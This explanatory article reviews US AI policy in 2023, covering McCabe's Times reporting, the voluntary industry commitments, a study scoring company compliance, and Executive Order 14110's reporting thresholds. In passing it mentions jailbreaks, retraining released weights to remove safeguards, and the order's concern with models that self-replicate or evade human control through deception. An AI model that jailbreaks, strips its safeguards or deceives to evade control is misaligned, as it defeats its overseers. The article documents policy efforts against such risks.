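# David McCabe's Reporting on Biden White House AI Policy and the 2023 Executive Order

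## McCabe's beat and the White House meeting of May 4, 2023

David McCabe covers technology policy for The New York Times from Washington. He previously covered it for The Hill, a newspaper about Congress, and for the news site Axios, where he was early to notice the growing backlash against large technology companies. The Times hired him in August 2019 to work alongside Cecilia Kang. In an announcement that Roush reprinted in *NY Times hires McCabe to cover tech policy* (2019), his new editors described the beat as Washington's attempts to check the power of the biggest tech companies and the companies' attempts to influence the result. They mentioned antitrust, privacy, hate speech and misinformation, but not artificial intelligence. Prowly's *David McCabe*, an entry in a journalist database, lists him as still on the beat years later, with stories on the sale of TikTok and the Google search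 monopoly case.

AI became a large part of tech policy after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Biden administration built its AI policy in stages over the following year. Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House on May 4, 2023. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments, and on October 30 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the 2023 order"), which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. McCabe covered the May meeting for the Times.

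### What a president could do without Congress

In spring 2023 the United States had no federal law regulating AI. Dozens of bills in Congress touched on AI, but in its June 2023 report *Safeguarding AI*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thought none of them was likely to pass.

A president in that position still has some tools. The best known is the executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. An order can tell agencies how to buy and use AI, and because the government is a large customer, its purchasing rules can push suppliers to change their products. The administration can steer research money that Congress has already granted, and enforcement agencies can apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and monopoly to AI companies. The White House can also call in chief executives and pressure them. Creating a licensing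 agency or new penalties for private companies requires a statute, though government lawyers can sometimes find the power they need in an old one, as they did for the 2023 order.

The administration had already tried several of these tools. In October 2022 its Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for how automated systems should protect people's data, shield them from discrimination and explain their actions. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, released its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems that Congress had ordered in 2020. Companies did not have to follow either document. In February 2023 Biden signed an executive order directing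 agencies to root out bias in the technology they design and use, but it gave private developers no instructions.

An April 2023 pledge had stronger backing because all four agencies that made it can take companies to court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, joined the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division in promising to use their existing powers against harms from AI. The FTC and the Justice Department also had some experience with tech companies. The NYU Stern Center cites successful actions against Twitter and Meta in cases involving targeted advertising.

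In April, Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence called the American approach to commercial AI "laissez-faire" in an article that Fortune ran as *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address the risks* (2023). He did not expect Biden's remarks that week to change this approach, though he welcomed the attention.

### The May 4 story

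McCabe's *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI* appeared under his byline alone. He reported that Harris and other officials met for more than an hour in the Roosevelt Room with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the AI start-up Anthropic, and told them they had a responsibility to take concerns about the technology seriously. Biden dropped in briefly. McCabe called the meeting the administration's most visible effort to confront calls for regulation, and the first White House gathering of major AI chief executives since the release of tools such as ChatGPT.

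In the statement McCabe quoted, Harris told the companies that they had an "ethical, moral and legal responsibility" for the safety and security of their products, and that every company must comply with existing laws. The ethical and moral parts amounted to a request, while the legal part rested on statutes already in force. Harris also spoke of advancing potential new regulations and supporting new legislation, in a passage that CFO Dive reported but McCabe's story did not include.

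McCabe covered the White House's three announcements that morning in one paragraph. The first was $140 million from the National Science Foundation for seven new AI research centers, which would bring the national total to 25. Drexel and Fist (2023) annotated the official fact sheet in *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* with Josh Wallin, their colleague at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Wallin compared the sum with estimated federal AI spending of more than $3.2 billion in fiscal 2022 and thought it might be very little by comparison, though perhaps useful for coordinating researchers. Fist put the cost of building one new state-of-the-art AI system at around $100 million, which made the funding for all seven centers less than the cost of two such systems.

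The administration also promised draft rules on how federal agencies develop, buy and use AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, would publish them for public comment over the summer. Of the three announcements, only this one would lead to binding instructions, and it would affect AI companies only as suppliers to the government.

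Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to let outsiders test their models in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, on a platform from the data company Scale AI. According to the fact sheet, thousands of participants would examine how well the models aligned with the Blueprint and the NIST framework. Critics had faulted both documents for lacking enforcement, and Drexel hoped the exercise would make them a bit more practical. Fist would have preferred such evaluations to happen before a company releases a system, but the DEF CON test covered existing ones.

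Officials gave reporters most of this information together, in a phone briefing on condition of anonymity and a fact sheet embargoed until 5 a.m. on the day of the meeting, according to the transcript in The White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). The Times separately obtained the invitation to the meeting. In it, Arati Prabhakar, the director of the science and technology office, proposed a candid talk about "the risks we each see" in current and near-term AI development and ways to reduce them. The invitation was a small scoop, but it is informative about tone. Prabhakar addressed the companies as partners whose view of the dangers the government wanted to hear. She also limited the stated agenda to current and near-term risks, which left out more distant fears about AI slipping from human control.

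Late in the story, McCabe made its only forecast, that concrete steps to rein in AI "may be more likely to come first from law enforcement agencies" in Washington, meaning bodies such as the FTC rather than the police. This was reasonable, since those agencies needed neither a new statute nor the companies' consent. His evidence was weaker, because he cited only statements of intent: the April pledge and a guest essay that Lina Khan, the FTC chair, had published in the Times the day before. Khan compared the moment to the birth of Google and Facebook and warned that AI, without proper regulation, could entrench the biggest companies and give scammers a potent tool. McCabe left out the part of her essay that best supported his forecast, her argument that the government already had ample legal authority over AI. CNN reported that argument in an account that KTVZ carried as *Biden administration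 unveils an AI plan ahead of meeting with tech CEOs*.

McCabe also cited Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who argued that governments gain from moving first on policy much as companies gain from moving first in a market. The European Union was already negotiating AI rules, and China was demanding that AI systems obey its censors. Wheeler's case for new American rules fits a little awkwardly with the forecast, because if the agencies moved first, they would be applying old law, and the United States would still have no new rules for other countries to copy.

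### What the readout and the Associated Press add

McCabe quoted five people by name, all current or former government officials: Harris, Biden, Prabhakar, Wheeler and Khan. He quoted no company executives or members of AI safety groups. Geoffrey Hinton, the pioneering researcher who had just resigned from Google to speak openly about the risks, appears in the story but is not quoted. The objections to AI come from unnamed critics, who worry that the systems are opaque and could discriminate, displace workers or spread disinformation. McCabe covered the government's position in detail but reported little about how the companies or their critics received it.

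The White House published its own readout with a full list of participants. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google met with ten officials, including Harris, Prabhakar, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and National Economic Council director Lael Brainard. The list does not include Khan or the attorney general, whom McCabe expected to act first, so they apparently did not attend.

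The readout also covers the substance of the meeting better than the Times story does. It lists three topics: how open companies should be about their AI systems, how to evaluate and verify the systems' safety, and how to secure them against attackers. The outcome it records was slight. The executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and committed to keep engaging with the administration.

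Meta's absence drew questions. An administration official told CNN that the meeting focused on companies "currently leading in the space," especially in consumer products. The standard for inclusion appears to have loosened by July, when The Washington Times (2023) listed Meta among the seven companies making promises at the White House.

Unlike McCabe, the Associated Press quoted outside experts. Two of them appeared in its preview of the meeting, *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (O'Brien and Boak, 2023), and again in the later account that SecurityWeek published as *Biden, Harris Meet With CEOs About AI Risks*. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the DEF CON test was a novel way to look for risks, but probably less thorough than a prolonged audit. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging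 Face, doubted that companies had tracked their training data well enough to disclose it usefully. Mitchell thought a strict disclosure law might force them to discard work and start again, but expected American decisions to favor the corporations instead.

The later account added the views of Adam Conner of the liberal-leaning Center for American Progress, who wanted stronger action from the White House and thought the next couple of months would decide whether the country led on AI rules or let others lead. It also quoted Biden telling the executives, in a video on his Twitter account, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger." The agency noted the FTC's scrutiny of AI companies but, unlike McCabe, did not suggest that enforcement might come before new rules. It did not quote the four chief executives either.

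### Microsoft asks for a license

Three weeks later, on May 25, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, one of the four companies, gave a speech in Washington to an audience that included members of Congress. CNN reported that he called for a new federal regulator to license cutting-edge AI development, with testing, safety standards and compulsory disclosure. His proposal went further than anything in the readout. Altman had suggested a similar idea at a Senate hearing earlier that month.

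Smith, whom the NYU Stern Center quotes, said a license would require a company to notify the government when it started testing a highly capable model and to share the results. After the government licensed the model for release, the company would have to keep monitoring it and report unexpected problems. Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune, likened the scheme to the banking rules that guard against fraud and money laundering. Smith also wanted export controls designed for AI, and circuit breakers that would let the operators of critical infrastructure, or the data centers they depend on, shut off an AI system.

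Creating a new regulator would require an act of Congress, but Biden could grant one of Smith's requests without Congress. Smith asked him to sign an executive order requiring agencies that buy AI tools to apply the NIST framework, which would put the government's purchasing power behind a voluntary document. He said Microsoft would adopt the framework across all its services and publish a yearly transparency report. Microsoft's policy paper, *Governing AI*, presented some of the company's commitments as a response to the May 4 White House meeting, so the meeting had at least one concrete result. The Washington Times reported the same day that the administration was working on a National AI Strategy.

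IBM disagreed in an op-ed published on the day of the speech. It wanted every existing agency to regulate AI within its own field, because those agencies understand the industries they oversee. Bank and hospital regulators are well placed to deal with dangers from particular uses of AI, such as deciding on loans or treatment. But if the danger lies in an underlying model, which thousands of products may share, none of these regulators sees the whole problem.

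The NYU Stern Center was skeptical of the companies' enthusiasm. It asked why they were rushing ahead with their models if the models were dangerous enough to need a federal license, and answered that the reason was profit. It added that corporations often endorse regulation they do not expect to happen to deflect demands that they police themselves, citing Meta's long campaign for social media rules as an example. The center allowed that the calls for regulation might be genuine this time, but it expected support to waver once lawmakers made specific proposals.

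Altman and many of the senators at his hearing argued for an agency because they thought Congress was too slow and partisan to keep up with AI. But only Congress could create one, and according to Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft Calls for a New U.S. Agency to Regulate AI* (2023), the idea was still far from becoming legislation. Three years later, Fortune (2026) quoted Smith making a similar complaint: "The government doesn't have the tools it needs."

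### Which stories carry McCabe's name

The Times covered Smith's speech, but McCabe's authorship of the story is unconfirmed. The Benton Institute's daily news digest entry, *Microsoft Calls for AI Rules to Minimize the Technology's Risks* (2023), and OODA Loop's summary of the coverage both credit the newspaper without naming a reporter.

Only two Times stories from 2023 and 2024 on the Biden administration and AI have a confirmed McCabe byline. That is few for a reporter on this beat and may well be an undercount. One is the May 4 story. The other is *U.S. Clears Way for Antitrust Inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024), published on June 5. A blog post, *U.S. trust-busters target GenAI triumvirate* (2024), also credits him with it. Neither story is about the voluntary commitments or the 2023 order.

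McCabe reported the June 2024 story differently from the May one, relying on two people with knowledge of confidential talks, one of them an FTC official, to reveal that the Justice Department and the FTC had divided up antitrust investigations of the three companies. The Associated Press credited the Times with reporting the news first, in a story that ABC News ran as *US antitrust enforcers will investigate leading AI companies Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI*. McCabe also mentioned in his June story that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI's data collection in July 2023, about three months before Biden signed the executive order.

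## The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, eleven weeks after the May meeting, Biden appeared in the Roosevelt Room with executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies intended to follow them until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The text sets no deadlines or penalties.

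Seamans's *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House* notes that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were missing from the list of companies. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) thought the list still included most of the companies able to build the most advanced systems. He and his colleagues annotated the announcement in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

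The commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they covered none of the AI products people were using that July. Fist pointed out that a new model only as capable as GPT-4 would also be exempt.

Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them built models comparable to GPT-4, so the July wording would have required little of them. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. It is also weaker in places; for example, companies need to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case." Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

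### The eight promises

The White House gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept its word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later wrote some, splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions with a standard for each. The companies never agreed to these standards, but they give an idea of what keeping the promises could mean. The companies promised to:

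1. Test models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, using both their own staff and outside experts.
2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The text does not specify what they must share. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that was not already public.
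3. Protect the weights of unreleased models, meaning the files that hold a trained model, from hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, through prizes or existing "bug bounty" programs. The text does not settle which flaws must qualify.
5. Develop watermarks or similar methods so that people can tell when audio or images come from AI.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits, safety tests and suitable uses of significant new models. The level of detail was up to them. Wang and colleagues wanted the results of adversarial tests, so Amazon, which described only its methods, got no credit on that point.
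7. Prioritize research on bias, discrimination and privacy, and "generally" empower their trust and safety teams and protect children. This is the vaguest of the eight. To count as empowered, a team had to have adequate resources or the authority to address risks.
8. Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and the public adapt to the technology. The text sets no minimum effort. Selling ordinary commercial services to drug developers did not count.

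### Outside testing, model weights and watermarks

The companies promised outside testing for every major public release within scope. Testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The text is fairly specific about what to look for but leaves open who chooses the experts, how long they get and what result should stop a release. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* noted that there was no common set of tests.

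Wang and colleagues gave credit for outside testing only if there was an organized exercise devoted to it and a description of what the outsiders did. A bug bounty was not enough. The standard was still not very demanding, since Scale AI and Stability AI met it by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, the DEF CON event that the White House had announced in May. Only Anthropic and OpenAI met the separate standard of covering every listed danger.

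Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model's capabilities. The companies promised to restrict access to employees who need it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment." The text does not define "appropriately" or specify which attackers the defenses should be able to stop. Wang and colleagues counted only protections that a company described as specific to its weights, not general cybersecurity.

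The promise covers only unreleased weights, so even perfect security would leave a large gap. The White House announcement added that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered," which Paul Scharre of CNAS called "a gaping hole." Once a company publishes its weights, other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 that week, and Scharre noted that an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

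The watermarking promise did not cover text. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, thought this was a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time were generally text-based. A watermark had to identify the service or model but not the user, and companies also promised tools for checking whether their system had made a particular item. There was no deadline for developing a watermark, and the promise applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed one.

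Amazon, for example, met the standard. It says every image or video from its Nova models carries a watermark. It also has a detection tool and sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that sets standards for labeling where media come from. But Withers warned that people can generally defeat watermarks by editing the content, so keeping this promise would do little to stop a determined forger.

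### The Times story and the reactions

The Times's July 21 news story was harsh about the commitments. The syndicated copy, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, has no byline, so McCabe's involvement is unconfirmed. The story called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and said every company could interpret them differently. It also said the rules would not restrain the companies' plans or hinder their technology, and experts said the companies' practices already reflected them.

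Its main example was security. The companies had promised strict protection without saying what that meant, and they had an interest in guarding their intellectual property anyway. The story added that even careful companies were vulnerable, citing Microsoft, which a week earlier had scrambled to counter a hack of US officials' email that the Chinese government had organized.

The Times gave two reasons for the companies to agree. They might forestall or shape legislation by policing themselves, and they could signal that they were handling the technology thoughtfully. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, suggested to NPR (2023) that big established firms also benefit because they can game such rules while newcomers have no say. The Times did not expect the agreement to slow the push for legislation, and it mentioned a coming executive order that might meet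 more resistance from the industry.

Company executives praised the commitments. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called them "an important first step" and a model for other governments. Brad Smith of Microsoft said they created a foundation for keeping AI's promise ahead of its risks. The Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reports that Smith also went beyond the pledge by repeating Microsoft's support for licensing highly capable models. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, said the commitments added "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. Her description is only partly accurate, because the commitments list concrete dangers to test for but don't specify how much testing is enough.

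Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation made a better defense of the commitments in ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023). They argued that governments can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws, which matters when the technology is changing quickly.

Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objected that the commitments were unenforceable and wanted Congress to require transparency and privacy protections. The privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement gave no method for holding companies accountable. Fist applauded the commitments but wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met them. He was especially worried about security, where a measure that exists on paper may not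 stop an attacker.

The White House also wanted binding rules. In its July document, it called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing AI's risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said the administration would ask Congress for the authority to hold companies accountable. In September the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action." But there was no guarantee that Congress would pass binding rules, and in the meantime the public had no good way to check what the companies were doing.

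Zients also told the Times that the commitments were Harris's idea, according to FedScoop's *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach*. Two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of White House operations told FedScoop that Harris and her office had led the effort, and one said that she followed up with the companies regularly. FedScoop published this when Harris was about to become the Democratic presidential nominee, so people close to the administration had some reason to give her generous credit. But the idea fits her record. As California's attorney general, she got companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft to agree to privacy principles.

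### Did the companies keep their promises?

A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told the AI news site Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He gave bug bounties as an example in Transformer's article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, but the commitment was worded so vaguely that the companies arguably complied. He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

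Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, made a separate assessment in 2023. Wang and colleagues report that their findings largely agree with his and with those of Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the original seven companies about their progress for MIT Technology Review in 2024. Six companies answered, and Heikkilä found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, reporting by outsiders and public reporting.

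The study by Wang and colleagues is more systematic. They collected what all 16 companies had published about their own conduct by the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to supplement a manual search. Two researchers independently answered each of the 30 questions for each company, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company got a point only if public documents showed that it met the standard. The average score was 53%.

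| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Scores varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
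|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper has two averages for weight security because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The average is 23% with the full marks Palantir gets in the charts and 17% with the zero it gets in the text. Full marks would also raise Palantir's total to 47%. Weight security has the lowest average either way. The watermarking average overstates how well the companies did, since half of them made no audio or image models and mostly got full marks by default, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%.

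These results mostly support the Times's "lowest common denominator" judgment. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, and all 16 met the promise to join a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium that NIST had set up. Few companies got credit for harder promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, access to their models. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI.

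The study's results seem to weaken the experts' claim that the promises matched existing practice. Among the original seven companies, Microsoft and Amazon got no credit for outside testing, and Inflection met barely a third of the standards. These companies may have been doing more than they published, since the study counted only public evidence and public reporting was the only commitment that required them to publish anything. Secrecy is easiest to defend for weight security, where a detailed account of the defenses could help an attacker. A zero in that category means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence; it doesn't show that a company broke its promise.

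The scoring also involved a lot of judgment. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers, and the researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. Meta got credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for its bug bounties, although Stein-Perlman had complained a few months earlier that the program excluded problems with the company's models. OpenAI may have improved the program by then, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

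A bigger limitation is that the study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior. The original signers did better than the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that those companies' business practices already fit the commitments more closely. They recommend that future signers report, perhaps six months later, what they have done about each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. The government has not become more open. In August 2026 it was keeping the text of its latest AI framework private, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

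## The executive order of October 30, 2023

Biden signed the order in the East Room three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to nearly 20,000 words but imposes only a few duties on AI companies. Most of it requires federal agencies to write guidelines, reports and plans, with deadlines of 30 to 540 days.

*Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) described the drafting. Biden told Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, that the government could not move at its normal pace. The cabinet and Biden's science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. On the Thursday before the signing, Biden spent 70 minutes on a final review scheduled for 30. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said the president had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had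 heard software clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Reed also watched a "Mission: Impossible" film about a rogue AI that sinks a submarine with Biden at Camp David, and said it gave the president plenty more to worry about. Aides have a reason to tell such stories, but the order does address both fake media and AI that evades human control.

### What companies had to do

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Biden Administration Issues Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that the order created no immediate obligations for private parties. Instead, it told the Commerce Department to impose duties on three groups:

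- Developers of the most powerful models would report on them to the government. Commerce had 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require this.
- Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster would report its location and total computing power, on the same schedule.
- Cloud companies would report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models. Commerce only had to propose this rule within 90 days.

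The order also asked companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. Screening was voluntary, but the order put indirect pressure on the companies by requiring agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed the screening framework.

### The reporting rule, step by step

The rule for developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad power to make companies support national security. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden compared this use of the law to wartime mobilization and the development of COVID vaccines. The order used the law only to collect information, and justified doing so by the need for safe and reliable AI in national defense and critical infrastructure.

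The rule applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gives three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last example went beyond the invitation to the May 2023 meeting, which had mentioned only current and near-term risks. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, such as training it to refuse.

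Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it, which makes this definition hard to apply in advance. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions and supplied temporary ones based mainly on computing power:

| What the rule covered | Temporary threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
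| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The temporary rule covered "any model" above the first two thresholds, so training compute alone apparently determined whether a model was covered until Commerce wrote its own conditions. This mattered especially in biology, where a model could cross the lower threshold with far fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

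A common estimate shows how large a model had to be. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 1 trillion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens:

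6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the general threshold. If the training data were mainly biological sequences, however, that total would be more than eight times the lower threshold that would apply. A cluster that just met the third threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, but would take longer in practice.

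Developers above the threshold had to report, among other things, their current and planned training activities on an ongoing basis, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to keep reporting who owned and held the model's weights and how they secured those weights. Few companies published much about weight security under the voluntary commitments, and this rule would at least have let the government see what protections they had.

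Third, companies had to report the results of red-teaming based on guidance that NIST would write, along with what they had done to reduce the dangers. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had conducted relating to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

At the signing, Biden made this rule sound much stricter than it was. He said the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and share independent test results. Neither requirement is in the text. The order doesn't require independent testers, and it gives no official the power to approve or block a release, so a developer could report alarming results and still release the model without breaking this rule. For the period before NIST's guidance, the order requires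 companies to report the results of tests they have already run but doesn't clearly require them to run any.

### What agencies had to do

The instructions to agencies take up most of the order. The main ones in six areas were:

| Area | Instructions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards | NIST writes guidelines for safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department builds tools to test for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. | 270 days |
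| Civil rights | The housing department issues guidance on tenant screening. The attorney general reports on AI in policing, sentencing and prisons. | 180 days for housing, 365 for the report |
| Workers | The Council of Economic Advisers reports on the labor market. The Labor Department publishes best practices for employers. | 180 days |
| Privacy | NIST writes guidelines for judging differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what shared data reveal about any one person. | 365 days |
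| Immigration | The State Department and Homeland Security speed up visas for AI experts. | 90 days |
| Government use | The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to manage their own AI. | 150 days |

The rules on government use were probably the order's strongest apart from the reporting rule. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices whenever its AI affected people's rights or safety. These could include checking for discrimination, telling people about the AI and letting them ask a human to review an adverse decision. The order drew the practices from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework, so agencies would have to follow parts of two documents that had been voluntary. It also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

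In May, Brad Smith of Microsoft had asked for an order requiring agencies to apply the NIST framework when buying AI. The October order partly met his request by requiring the budget office to bring AI contracts into line with the office's guidance. In Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say*, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, said that such rules would spread to the private sector.

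The order was weaker where it dealt with independent regulators, which a president cannot direct in the same way as other agencies. Under the order, the FTC "is encouraged to consider" using its rulemaking power, "as it deems appropriate." Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, incorrectly write that the order instructs the FTC to use this power. McCabe had predicted in May that law enforcement agencies might act first, and the order left the FTC to decide whether to do so.

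The order also set a slow schedule for labeling AI content, one of Biden's personal priorities. Commerce had 240 days to report on methods such as watermarking and another 180 to write guidance. The budget office then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label their own official content. If each step took all the time allowed, the last would be finished in June 2025, after Biden's term ended. These steps did not require private companies to label their content.

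Daniel Ho, a professor of law and political science at Stanford, doubted that agencies had enough technical staff for so much work. Ho had followed earlier executive orders on AI and could verify that agencies had carried out less than half of the required actions.

### The Times story and Roose's column

David Sanger and Cecilia Kang wrote the Times's main story before the White House released the order's text, and Boak and O'Brien also wrote theirs before the release. In *Biden to Issue First Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Sanger and Kang, 2023), they explained the order's limits well, reporting that watermarking would be a recommendation, that the White House could not order the FTC to write regulations, and that the order largely did not address existing chatbots, which people could already use to spread disinformation about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

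They were less accurate about testing. They wrote that the most advanced products would have to undergo tests to assure that nobody could use them to make biological or nuclear weapons. The order required reports rather than assurance, and its temporary list of tests did not mention nuclear weapons. They also assigned the study of the labor market partly to the National Economic Council, but the order assigned it to the Council of Economic Advisers. These mistakes are understandable in a story based on officials' descriptions, and Biden himself described the testing requirement the same way the next day.

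Kevin Roose, by contrast, had access to the order's full text. In *With Executive Order, White House Tries to Balance A.I.'s Potential and Peril* (2023), he wrote that the order took a "middle path," with modest rules that let development continue largely undisturbed. He noted that the Defense Production Act could make the rules enforceable, unlike the voluntary commitments. Given the lack of action in Congress, he also expected the order to be the clearest set of guardrails the country would get for the foreseeable future.

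Roose assured readers that companies would not have to disclose the size of their models or their training methods. The order doesn't explicitly require either disclosure, but it does require information on "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training. Commerce could have read that broadly, and the government would have learned from any report that a model was above the threshold.

### The July forecast about China

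The July 21 Times story, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran it, had described a coming executive order with a different purpose. That order would address how to keep China and other competitors from obtaining new AI programs and the components for building them, through new restrictions on advanced chips and on exports of large language models. Communications Today's version, *Seven AI giants pledge to safeguard development of technology in US*, was more cautious, saying only that the order "is expected to involve" such restrictions.

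The 2023 order never mentions China and restricts no exports. Its closest measure to an export restriction is the proposed rule on foreign customers of cloud companies, which would have let the government learn who was training large models on American computers but not stopped them. Companies' reports on how they protect their model weights could also have helped prevent theft. Elsewhere the order favors cooperation, promising to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors."

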